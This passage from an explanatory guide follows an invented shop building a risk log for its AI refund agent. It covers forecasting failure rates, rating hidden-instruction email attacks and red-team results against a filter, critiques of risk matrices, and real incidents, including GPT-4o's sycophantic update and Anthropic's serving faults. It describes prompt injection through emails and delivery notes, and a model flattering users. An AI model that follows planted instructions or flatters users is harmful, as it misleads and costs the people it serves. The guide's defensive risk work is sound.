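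The shop may care more about the chance of at least one failure among all its queries. If each query runs once and has elicitation probability pᵢ, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

The researchers tested the forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of queries and compared each forecast with the highest probability in a much larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

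Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

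Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model may act differently when it has real tools.

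The forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same population as the test queries, and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. The experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold. Because the curve depends on ten values, one unusual query can move it a lot. The researchers could read most probabilities directly from the model, but the shop, if it rents its model, may have to pay to run each query thousands of times to measure a chance of 0.1%.

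The method therefore suits accidents better than attacks. The shop could use ordinary emails to forecast how often the agent might send a customer's address to someone else, since customers who write about late parcels aren't trying to cause this. The method would forecast R-08 poorly, because a thief who finds a working delivery note will use it again and may share it. Any forecast the team records should include a range of at least a factor of ten in each direction. A forecast of one leaked address in 10,000 emails would then mean anything from 2 to 200 leaks a month.

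## Combining the evidence and rating the risk

By early December 2026, the invented shop's log contains all five kinds of evidence, and several items concern the same weakness. Before the team can rate R-07, the hidden instruction in an email, it must decide which findings belong to that entry and how many separate events they describe.

### One entry or two

Software security has a well-used rule for when to count two flaws separately. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws normally get separate CVE numbers if engineers can fix one without fixing the other. If one flaw occurs only when another does, the two share a number.

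R-10 is one entry because none of the three causes of the double refunds would have cost the shop money without the others. R-07 and R-08 both occur because the model tends to follow strangers' instructions, but they remain separate entries because the shop could fix R-08 without changing R-07. It could keep delivery notes out of the prompt, which would end R-08, but it can't keep out the emails that cause R-07.

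A strict reading of the rule would create a new entry for every trick that gets past the filter, since engineers could block each trick separately. The CVE Program avoids this by advising that a way around an inherently imperfect detector is not normally a separate flaw. White text in an email and an instruction in an attached PDF are therefore two pieces of evidence for R-07.

The log has to depart from the rule in one respect, by allowing several entries for one weakness, such as R-07 and the entry on leaked addresses. This is because its entries are risks rather than the vulnerabilities that CVE numbers identify.

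When people can't tell whether two flaws have separate fixes, the CVE rules recommend giving them a single number. This is a sensible default for a log too, because the team can easily split an entry later, whereas two entries for one problem may have two owners who each think the other is repairing it. If the team merges entries, it should keep the abandoned number in the log with an explanation, as the CVE rules require for published records. Old test reports will still refer to that number.

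### Counting each event once

The 41 double refunds in the payment records include the one the customer with the lamp complained about, so adding her complaint would count that refund twice and give 42. That mistake is easy to spot, but it would be harder if the payment had also led to a bank query and a database alarm, and three people had logged the three reports on different days.

The team can give each event its own number, based on the order and the refund time, and attach every report of the event to that number. The team should keep all the reports, because each may add a detail and together they make it more certain that the event happened, but it should count the event only once.

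Drug regulators have the same problem on a much larger scale. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) is entirely about duplicate reports of suspected adverse reactions. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025) says that duplicates make it harder to detect real side effects. It also notes that patients, reactions and dates vary less in mass campaigns, such as vaccination drives, so reports about two patients can look like duplicate reports about one.

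The shop could make the same mistake. If the database is slow for an hour during a lamp sale, several customers may receive a second refund of 60 euros within minutes of each other. Software that matches reports by amount and date would treat these refunds as one event, so the event number should include the order number.

The team can also count the same evidence twice in a rating when it reuses a test. If the engineer's two successful delivery notes work again next month, the team has confirmed an old finding, but it still knows of only two notes that work.

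### What each kind of evidence can support

A rating needs a cause, a frequency, a severity and a judgement about the safeguards. The five kinds of evidence contribute unequally to these:

| Evidence | Cause | Frequency | Severity | Strength of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A possible path | Nothing | The worst the agent's permissions allow | Which safeguards are on the path, but not whether they work |
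| Threat monitoring | Methods that attackers use | A minimum number of attempts | Losses at other organisations | Attacks stopped, but not attacks missed |
| Incident report | The actual cause, if an investigation confirms it | A minimum count, or a rate if the team knows the exposure | The actual loss | Proof that a safeguard failed |
| Red-team finding | A method that works | Successes per attempt by these testers, but not how often anyone will try | What an attacker could reach in the copy they tested | Proof that someone can get past a safeguard |
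| Robustness test | Support for a suspected cause, if the test changes one thing at a time | A failure rate for inputs of the kind tested | Only the outcomes the test counts | An upper limit on failures for inputs of that kind |

For an attack, the frequency comes from two rows. Monitoring shows how many people try it, and red teams and tests show what share of attempts might succeed. An entry that relies on only one of these can be badly wrong. For example, an attack that works nine times in ten does no harm if nobody tries it.

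### Three results that seem to disagree

Three evidence items bear on how often the attack in R-07 succeeds:

| Item | What the team did | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-14, fixed test | Sent public and newly written attack emails to a copy of the agent | 300 | 0 |
| E-15, monitoring | Counted real emails with hidden instructions, August to October 2026 | 90 | None confirmed |
| E-16, red team | Two testers who knew how the filter worked each wrote 20 different emails, 4 December | 40 | 2 |

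Adding the two tests together and reporting 2 successes in 340 attempts, or 0.6%, would be wrong because the testers wrote better attacks than those in E-14. If each email in E-14 had had a 5% chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would have been about one in five million. One of the testers' two successful emails hid its instruction in an attachment, a method E-14 hadn't tested.

The red team succeeded in two of 40 attempts, a rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 17%. By the 3/n rule, E-14 gives an upper bound of about 1%, but only for emails like those in the test.

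The monitoring result needs more careful interpretation, because "no confirmed incident" could have several explanations. Each night a scanner checks all incoming mail, including emails that passed the filter, and counts the emails with hidden instructions. It found about 30 a month but doesn't keep them. The shop relies on weekly staff checks of refunds to find successful attacks, but an unauthorised refund can look much like any other.

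If attempts succeed independently, the chance of a quarter with no confirmed success depends on the true success rate and on how many successes the staff notice:

| True success rate | Staff notice every success | Staff notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 1% | 10% |

For example, if each attempt has a 5% chance of success and staff notice every success, the chance of no confirmed incidents in 90 attempts is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. If staff notice only half of the successes, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of leading to a confirmed incident, and the chance of none is 0.975⁹⁰, or about 10%.

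A quiet quarter is unsurprising at a success rate of 1%, so it is weak evidence for whether the rate is 1% or zero. It is stronger evidence against a rate of 5%. A quiet quarter is about 40 times as likely at 1% as at 5% if staff notice every success in the weekly check, but only about six times as likely if they notice half.

### Weaker attackers, missed incidents or luck

The real attackers may be less skilled than the testers. Most of them probably copy tricks from the internet, and nobody has explained the filter to them. In that case, 5% is a fair estimate for a well-informed attacker but too high for the people now writing to the shop.

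Some attacks may also have succeeded without anyone noticing. At a 5% success rate, the shop would expect four or five unauthorised refunds among the thousands it pays in a quarter. Complaints may not reveal them, because customers complained about only one of the 41 double refunds.

Luck could also have affected either result. If the true success rate were 5% and staff noticed every success, the shop would have to be very lucky to have none succeed in 90 attempts. But the testers may have been lucky instead. If the true rate for their emails were 1%, they would still have had about a 6% chance of at least two successes in 40 attempts.

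These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different responses. The shop is already losing money if incidents are going unnoticed, but if the attackers are weak, the shop is safe only until a more skilled one arrives. The team could learn more by having the scanner keep the emails it counts. Staff could then check what happened to each order, and engineers could replay the emails on the test copy to measure how often these real attacks succeed.

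### The rating of R-07

The expected loss is

loss per quarter = attempts × success rate × loss per success

With 90 attempts a quarter, a 5% success rate and a maximum refund of 200 euros, the shop would expect about 4.5 successes a quarter, costing at most 900 euros. At 1%, it would expect about 0.9 successes, costing at most 180 euros. The team takes 1% as its best guess because it fits the quiet quarter better, and uses 5% as the top of the range because the red team reached it. Both choices are judgements. The range leaves out 17%, the top of the red team's interval, because that rate would mean about 15 successes a quarter, and the staff would almost certainly have noticed some.

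The shop adds these fields to the entry:

| Field | R-07, version 2, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evidence items | E-04 (EchoLeak), E-14, E-15, E-16 |
| Expected frequency | 0 to 5 successes a quarter; best guess 1 |
| Severity | Up to 200 euros per success |
| Expected loss | 0 to 900 euros a quarter; best guess up to 180 |
| Assumptions | About 90 attempts a quarter; attackers no better than the red team |
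| Confidence | Low: 40 red-team attempts, and staff may miss successes |
| What would change the rating | A confirmed success, more attempts, or a result from replaying real attack emails |

The range describes averages, and individual quarters will vary. If the true success rate is 5%, about 4% of quarters would have nine or more successes, which could cost 1,800 euros or more.

The money figure also leaves out the hours staff spend investigating and the trust the shop would lose if a newspaper printed the trick. It is based on a fixed number of attempts, although each success gives the attacker a reason to try again and tell others. If a working email spread and the shop received 3,000 attempts a month, a 5% success rate would cost up to 30,000 euros a month.

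### Likelihood-by-severity grids

At this point, many organisations would place R-07 on a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. Each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high, and a risk that is both likely and severe gets a high priority. Someone has to assign the priorities before anyone places a risk, or people will be tempted to adjust the grid to get the answer they want.

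The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the grid as a quick way to draw senior managers' attention to the most significant issues without giving them too much detail. But Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the method has mathematical faults. A typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

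Even a small grid can rank risks wrongly. Suppose the shop calls a risk "frequent" if it occurs more than 50 times a year and "costly" if each occurrence costs more than 50 euros. A risk with neither label is rated low, a risk with one is medium, and a risk with both is high.

| Risk | Times a year | Cost each time | Yearly cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item sent | 40 | 35 euros | 1,400 euros | Low |
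| Voucher issued twice | 60 | 15 euros | 900 euros | Medium |

The shop would deal with the vouchers first, although wrong items cost it more. In both rows, the frequency and the cost add up to 75. Among all risks with that total, those rated low cost at least 1,250 euros a year, and those rated medium cost less. The shop would do better choosing between a low and a medium one at random, and Cox calls such a grid "worse than useless".

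This fault appears when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe risks tend to be rare. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) argue that this pattern is common because organisations have already worked to make their worst accidents rare. They tested the criticism on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires.

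Risks in the low cells differed by a factor of 1,000, but no infection in a medium cell had a lower risk value than one in a low cell. The researchers got a wrong ranking only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these landed in medium cells with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus in a low cell had a value of 3. The severity values were the researchers' own judgements, so the test can't establish how often grids misrank risks in practice, but it suggests that the worst case is less common than the theory might imply.

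Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using grids, but only to inform decisions, not to drive them. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner responding directly to Cox, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He defends grids partly because they provoke good discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) instead argues for replacing grids with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

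For R-07, the shop already has numerical ranges, so a grid could only remove information. If the grid's likelihood levels were less than one success a quarter, one to three, and more than three, R-07's range would cover all three. If a manager wants to see a grid, the team can draw the entry as a bar across three cells and still rank entries by their numerical ranges.

A grid would do more damage for R-08, because the frequency is unknown and a grid has no cell for that. Someone would have to guess a level, and a month later the guess would look like a finding. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can also hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, so any figure the team enters for R-08 should be a range with its assumptions next to it.

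### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers can't wait for accidents to supply the data. It divides the path to a harm into steps and estimates the probability of each. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for general-purpose AI in 2025. In simplified form, their calculation is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

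Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Assessors can draw on any kind of evidence but have to judge how well it fits the step. In the paper's example, a red team gets past a safety filter 30% of the time. The assessors check the test conditions and use the 30% as partial evidence for the step in which someone gets around the safeguards, not as the probability of harm. The 5% in E-16 has the same role in R-07.

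The method then assigns each estimate to a level. Severity has six levels, and most of the likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Defining the levels in numbers helps with one of Cox's complaints, that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because they read the words differently. But the method still uses a grid to convert each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and some of the old faults remain. For example, the fourth severity level runs from 40,000 deaths to 3.5 million, so it groups together harms of very different sizes.

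The grid can also rate a scenario with lower expected harm as the higher risk. A scenario with a 90% chance of killing 600 people has an expected toll of 540 and gets risk level 5. A scenario with a 1-in-50-million chance of killing 500 million people has an expected toll of 10 and gets level 6. Some people would defend this order on the grounds that society could recover from the first disaster and perhaps not from the second. That view is reasonable, but it is a value judgement built into the grid, and users should know about it.

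When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the framework then keeps the highest estimate. It also reports the highest risk level among related scenarios, so that milder ones don't lower the rating. This caution suits catastrophes, but in the shop's log it would push most entries towards the top of their range and make them harder to rank. The team would do better to record each person's estimate and the reason for the difference.

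The shop can't use the severity scale, because its lowest level starts at one death or 10 million dollars in damage. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that the work takes a lot of expertise, that people are bad at telling very small probabilities apart, and that two teams may get different answers.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid with a calculation. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them, producing a distribution of possible losses. This gives statements such as "a 10% chance of losing more than a million dollars this year", which can be checked against actual losses.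 If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is consistent with almost any outcome.

The method is meant for dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the shop can do a small version by hand. Suppose the team gives success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. It also guesses that there is a 10% chance of a working email spreading, which would raise the number of attempts from 90 a quarter to 9,000. At 200 euros per refund, the expected losses are:

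| Attempts a quarter | Success rate 0.1% | Success rate 1% | Success rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (probability 90%) | 18 euros | 180 euros | 900 euros |
| 9,000 (probability 10%) | 1,800 euros | 18,000 euros | 90,000 euros |

Weighting each cell by its probability gives an expected loss of about 3,500 euros a quarter, and more than 90% of this comes from the second row. The team has spent most of its effort on the success rate, but the result depends mainly on a guess about how many people will try. The calculation also underestimates the loss by treating the success rate and the number of attempts as independent, because people would share an email that works. But the shop wouldn't let 100 attempts a day continue for three months. If it turned off automatic refunds after one day, it would lose about 1,000 euros at a 5% success rate, so reacting quickly matters more here than rating the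 risk more precisely.

### Who may accept the risk

Once the team has rated a risk, someone has to decide whether the organisation can accept it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, risk management standards call for comparing the rating with criteria set beforehand. One common approach divides risks into those nobody can justify, those the organisation should reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to leave alone. If a risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and assesses it again before going ahead.

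In aviation, the regulator sets the limit. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set their own limits, and Ziosi and colleagues report that these limits usually concern what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. They add that developers often leave out a safety margin, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one to cover weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

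The shop applies a margin by comparing the limit with the top of the range. Suppose the head of support systems can accept an expected loss of up to 1,000 euros a quarter for one entry, as set out on the log's front page. R-07's best guess of 180 euros is well below this limit, but the top of its range is 900 euros, and a single day of copied attacks could add another 1,000. The decision should go to the finance director.

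The standards require results to go to the appropriate level of an organisation but don't specify who should receive them. That person should control the budget that would bear the loss and be able to switch the agent off. It shouldn't be the engineer who built the filter or a manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds. Nobody at the shop can accept certain risks on its behalf. If the agent leaks a customer's address, the customer suffers most of the harm, and the shop has legal duties even if its finance director has signed off on the risk.

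The same problem arises with trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle that an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This works when the same people bear both risks. The shop could tolerate more refund fraud because it has fixed the double refunds, but it couldn't use that saving to justify more leaked addresses.

Someone also has to look at the total, because R-07, R-08, R-10 and R-11 can all lead to refunds the shop doesn't owe, and four losses that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. The team can add expected losses in euros as long as it has counted each event only once, but it can't add grid ratings, because no fixed number of low risks equals a medium one.

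The acceptance needs a written record, partly because the person who signed it may have left by the time anyone asks. For R-07, it looks like this:

| Field | Acceptance of R-07 |
|---|---|
| Accepted by | Finance director, 5 December 2026; the head of support systems remains the owner |
| What the acceptance covers | R-07, version 2, in configuration C-1 with the new check on second refunds |
| Rating at the time | 0 to 900 euros a quarter, low confidence; a wave of copied attacks could cost more |
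| Reasons | Customers value fast refunds, and the likely loss is small |
| Options considered | Staff approval for every refund (too slow); a daily ceiling on automatic refunds (the owner will report on the cost by 15 January) |
| Conditions | The scanner keeps the emails it counts; staff approve all refunds from the day attempts exceed ten |
| Disagreement | The engineer thinks 5% is too low for an attacker who can see the agent's replies |
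| Ends | 5 March 2027, or earlier if someone confirms a success or the configuration changes |

The disagreement line is the one people are most likely to leave blank. If the engineer turns out to be right, the record will show that the shop knew of the objection, which may be embarrassing. The next person will also know from the record which assumption to check first.

Developers of more powerful systems may need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues question whether this approach suits AI that changes quickly, since a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. A one-page acceptance has the same weaknesses, but its expiry date limits how long the shop can rely on it.

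## Keeping the log current as the system and its attackers change

The finance director of the invented shop accepted R-07, the risk of a hidden instruction in an email, for one configuration and for three months. The acceptance needs both limits because evidence goes out of date. For example, E-14, the clean test of 300 hostile emails, will no longer describe the shop's system once the shop switches to a different model.

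Evidence items can expire at different times. A new model makes attack success rates out of date immediately, but the threat model stays valid as long as the diagram matches the system. The report on EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, describes a different system, so changing the shop's agent doesn't make the report out of date.

The shop's log is already a little out of date. The December items describe their configuration as C-1 "with the new check on second refunds". The added check makes it a different configuration, so the team renames it C-2.

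### Changes that reopen an entry

| Change | Example at the shop | What the team can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier releases a better model and the shop switches | Any success or failure rate measured on the old model |
| Instructions | Someone adds a line asking for shorter replies | That the agent still checks an order before refunding it |
| Tools | The agent can now change delivery addresses | That the threat model includes every path |
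| Permissions | The refund limit rises | The severity |
| Data | The prompt now includes customers' product reviews | That the filter sees everything strangers write |
| Users | The shop starts selling to companies, which order 50 lamps at a time | Failure rates measured on private customers' emails |
| Safeguards | A support worker switches off the filter to clear a backlog | That anything will stop the 270 emails the filter blocked in E-14 |
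| Supplier's unannounced update | The model keeps its name but behaves differently | That the configuration in the log is the one in use |

The shop decides on most of these changes itself, so it can require a log check before approving them. The last change is harder to track because the shop may not know it has happened. Two AI developers have published detailed accounts of how this happens.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

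In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

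Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the favorable results and the testers' concerns, and it decided to launch the update.

The tests missed the problem because OpenAI had no launch-approval test that tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related behavior, but their work hadn't become part of the approval process. The trial with users was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people is likely to do well on such a trial.

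The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days meant a great deal of exposure.

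A risk log would have listed sycophancy as a risk with no test, and included the testers' unease as evidence, with a date and a name. That might not have changed the decision, since OpenAI knew about the unease and overruled it. Afterwards, the company committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

A model's name is also a poor record of its version. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it didn't announce this one prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle. A configuration field containing only "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" would have been the same before, during and after the fault, so the field needs a date as well.

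### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

A supplier can alter a model's behavior without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the servers and software that run Claude.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Meanwhile, a wrong setting made some models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A rewrite of the code that picks each next word also triggered a hidden bug that sometimes discarded the most likely word.

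Users noticed first and started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't connect the jump with the server change, because such changes are routine.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The scores also varied a lot by chance. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported, which left them with few examples to study. The symptoms also differed from one platform to another.

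The average of 0.8% was also misleading, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some customers were therefore affected much more than the average suggests, while others saw nothing wrong. If the shop had tested its agent in those weeks, its 300 emails would not have counted as independent trials, because all of them might have reached healthy servers, or a long run of them might have reached a faulty one.

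Anthropic told customers about the problem before the full account came out. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said that new serving software had degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. Anthropic then reported on the investigation through September in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices. The shop can subscribe to its supplier's notices and mark any test it ran during an affected period as suspect.

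### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next case involved the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
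- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, and the agent forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final reply. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

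The models and their API hadn't changed. A shop whose agent called the model through the API had no reason to reopen its log entries, but a team that had built on Claude Code did. Both could accurately have recorded their model as "Claude Opus 4.6", so the model name alone wouldn't have shown which entries needed another look.

The word limit had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers found the damage only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The reasoning bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

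LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) is not quite fair in accusing Anthropic of silently degrading Claude Code for seven weeks, because Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the program. But customers did wait about seven weeks for a full explanation, and users' reports did more than the official tests to uncover the faults.

### Monitoring a system in use

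There is little agreed method for catching such faults after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the problem for NIST in a report numbered AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. (They give the attendance as over 250, although the figures they list for each workshop add up to 216.) They sort monitoring into six categories, and the shop could find something to watch in each:

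| Category | Question | What the shop could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of late parcels that the agent refunds |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Empty results from the order database |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Whether staff read refund requests before approving them |
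| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Emails with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | How quickly staff report a leaked address |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers who write poor English get fewer refunds |

The last category fits a shop poorly, and the example is forced. The gaps that practitioners described fit better. They lacked standards for what to measure, baselines for comparison, and thresholds that require action. They found gradual decline hard to detect, partly because the right answers are often late, expensive or missing. At the shop, nobody knows whether a refund was correct until someone reads the email and looks up the parcel. Logs are also scattered, and the shop's are split between its own servers, the payment company and the model's supplier. Participants also mentioned the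 cost of monitoring and the shortage of people able to do it.

These are experts' reports of their difficulties, so they don't show which gaps cause the most harm. The survey covers papers only up to June 2025. Human factors came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that research may be neglecting that area.

The survey leaves some questions open, including how often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation. Each entry in a small log can specify both. R-07 already has such a trigger, since staff must approve every refund from the day attempts exceed ten.

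### Stronger attackers

An entry can also go out of date even if the system hasn't changed. A postal strike changes what customers write, a newspaper publishes a trick that works, or the people who check refunds every week stop looking closely. Attackers also get better tools.

Much of this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor those users or take the model back. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight models were as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability was about four months in May, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

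The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and they have no active defenders. AISI also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April.

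Any claim in the log that "only an expert could do this" therefore needs a date next to it. If a red team uses today's best closed model to get past the shop's filter, the team should assume that a thief could have a comparable tool, with no safeguards, by mid-2027.

Attackers' tools also improve between reviews. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, it grows by about 40% between quarterly reviews and more than quadruples in a year.

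For a shop, the cost of an attack probably matters more than what the best tool can do. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open-weight model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. If a new way past the shop's filter cost 1,000 euros to develop, a thief would need five refunds of 200 euros to break even, but a single refund would more than cover the cost if the limit were 5,000 euros.

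None of these studies measured how well a model writes emails that fool a support agent. The shop can use the six to seven months to choose a review date, but it has no basis for scaling R-07's success rate. Defenders benefit from better models too. When Anthropic reran its automated code review on the Claude Code change that contained the reasoning bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The shop could give its old threat model to each new model and ask it what is missing.

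### R-07 with a new model and a higher limit

Suppose that in January 2027 the shop wants to replace the agent's model and raise its refund limit from 200 to 5,000 euros, so that staff no longer have to approve refunds for televisions. The team calls the proposed configuration C-3.

Each entry lists the components it depends on, so the team can search the log for everything a change touches. A search for "model" finds R-07, R-08, R-10 and R-11. A search for "refund limit" finds those four and R-09. R-09 is included because an intruder who rewrote the agent's instructions could now pay out far more. The search also finds the attack paths the team had struck out because they needed a refund of 5,000 euros, which the payment system would now allow.

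Next, the team marks the affected evidence as stale for C-3. E-14 (the fixed test) and E-16 (the red-team exercise) were run on the old model. E-15 (the monitoring result) is only partly stale. The rate of 30 hostile emails a month still holds because it describes the attackers' activity, but the absence of confirmed successes depended on the old agent. The team keeps the stale items because somebody may want to return to the old model.

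Then it repeats the tests. Simply rerunning E-14 would say very little about the new model, because the filter stopped 270 of the 300 emails before any model read them. To compare the models, the engineers switch off the filter on the test copy. They also need many more emails. The number of test cases per version is about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two attack success rates the team wants to tell apart. The factor 7.85 reflects the chances of error that the team accepts. Here, two equally vulnerable models would appear to differ 5% of the time (the significance level), and the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time (its power). For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives

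7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 770

With 300 emails per version, the team would miss such a rise more often than not. Smaller rises take many more emails to detect. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per version, while a rise from 1% to 10% takes only about 100. The team can use fewer emails if it sends the same ones to both models and looks only at those with different results. If every email that fools the old model also fools the new one, about 400 are enough.

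The team also has to test the old model, so it does this before the supplier withdraws that model. The old model requests a refund for 8 of the 770 emails and the new one for 10. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the new model might still be up to about 1.3 percentage points worse.

The engineers also replay the two emails that succeeded in E-16, and both now fail. Two testers then attack the complete system with the filter on and get two refunds from 40 new emails, just as before. The team sees no reason to change its estimates of 1% and 5%.

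The next step is a limited release, in which the new model answers 5% of emails for a week with the old limit in place. That is about 2,300 emails, enough to show whether it refunds late parcels or annoys customers. The release will reveal almost nothing about R-07, because only about seven hostile emails arrive in a week and the new model will most likely receive none of them. It is no test of R-10 either, because the database returned an empty result for an already refunded order only about twice a week.

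The new rating looks like this:

| Field | R-07, version 2 (C-2) | R-07, version 3 (C-3, proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a quarter | 90 | 90, though a bigger prize may attract more |
| Success rate | Best guess 1%, top of range 5% | The same, from new tests |
| Loss per success | Up to 200 euros | Up to 5,000 euros |
| Expected loss, best guess | Up to 180 euros a quarter | Up to 4,500 euros a quarter |
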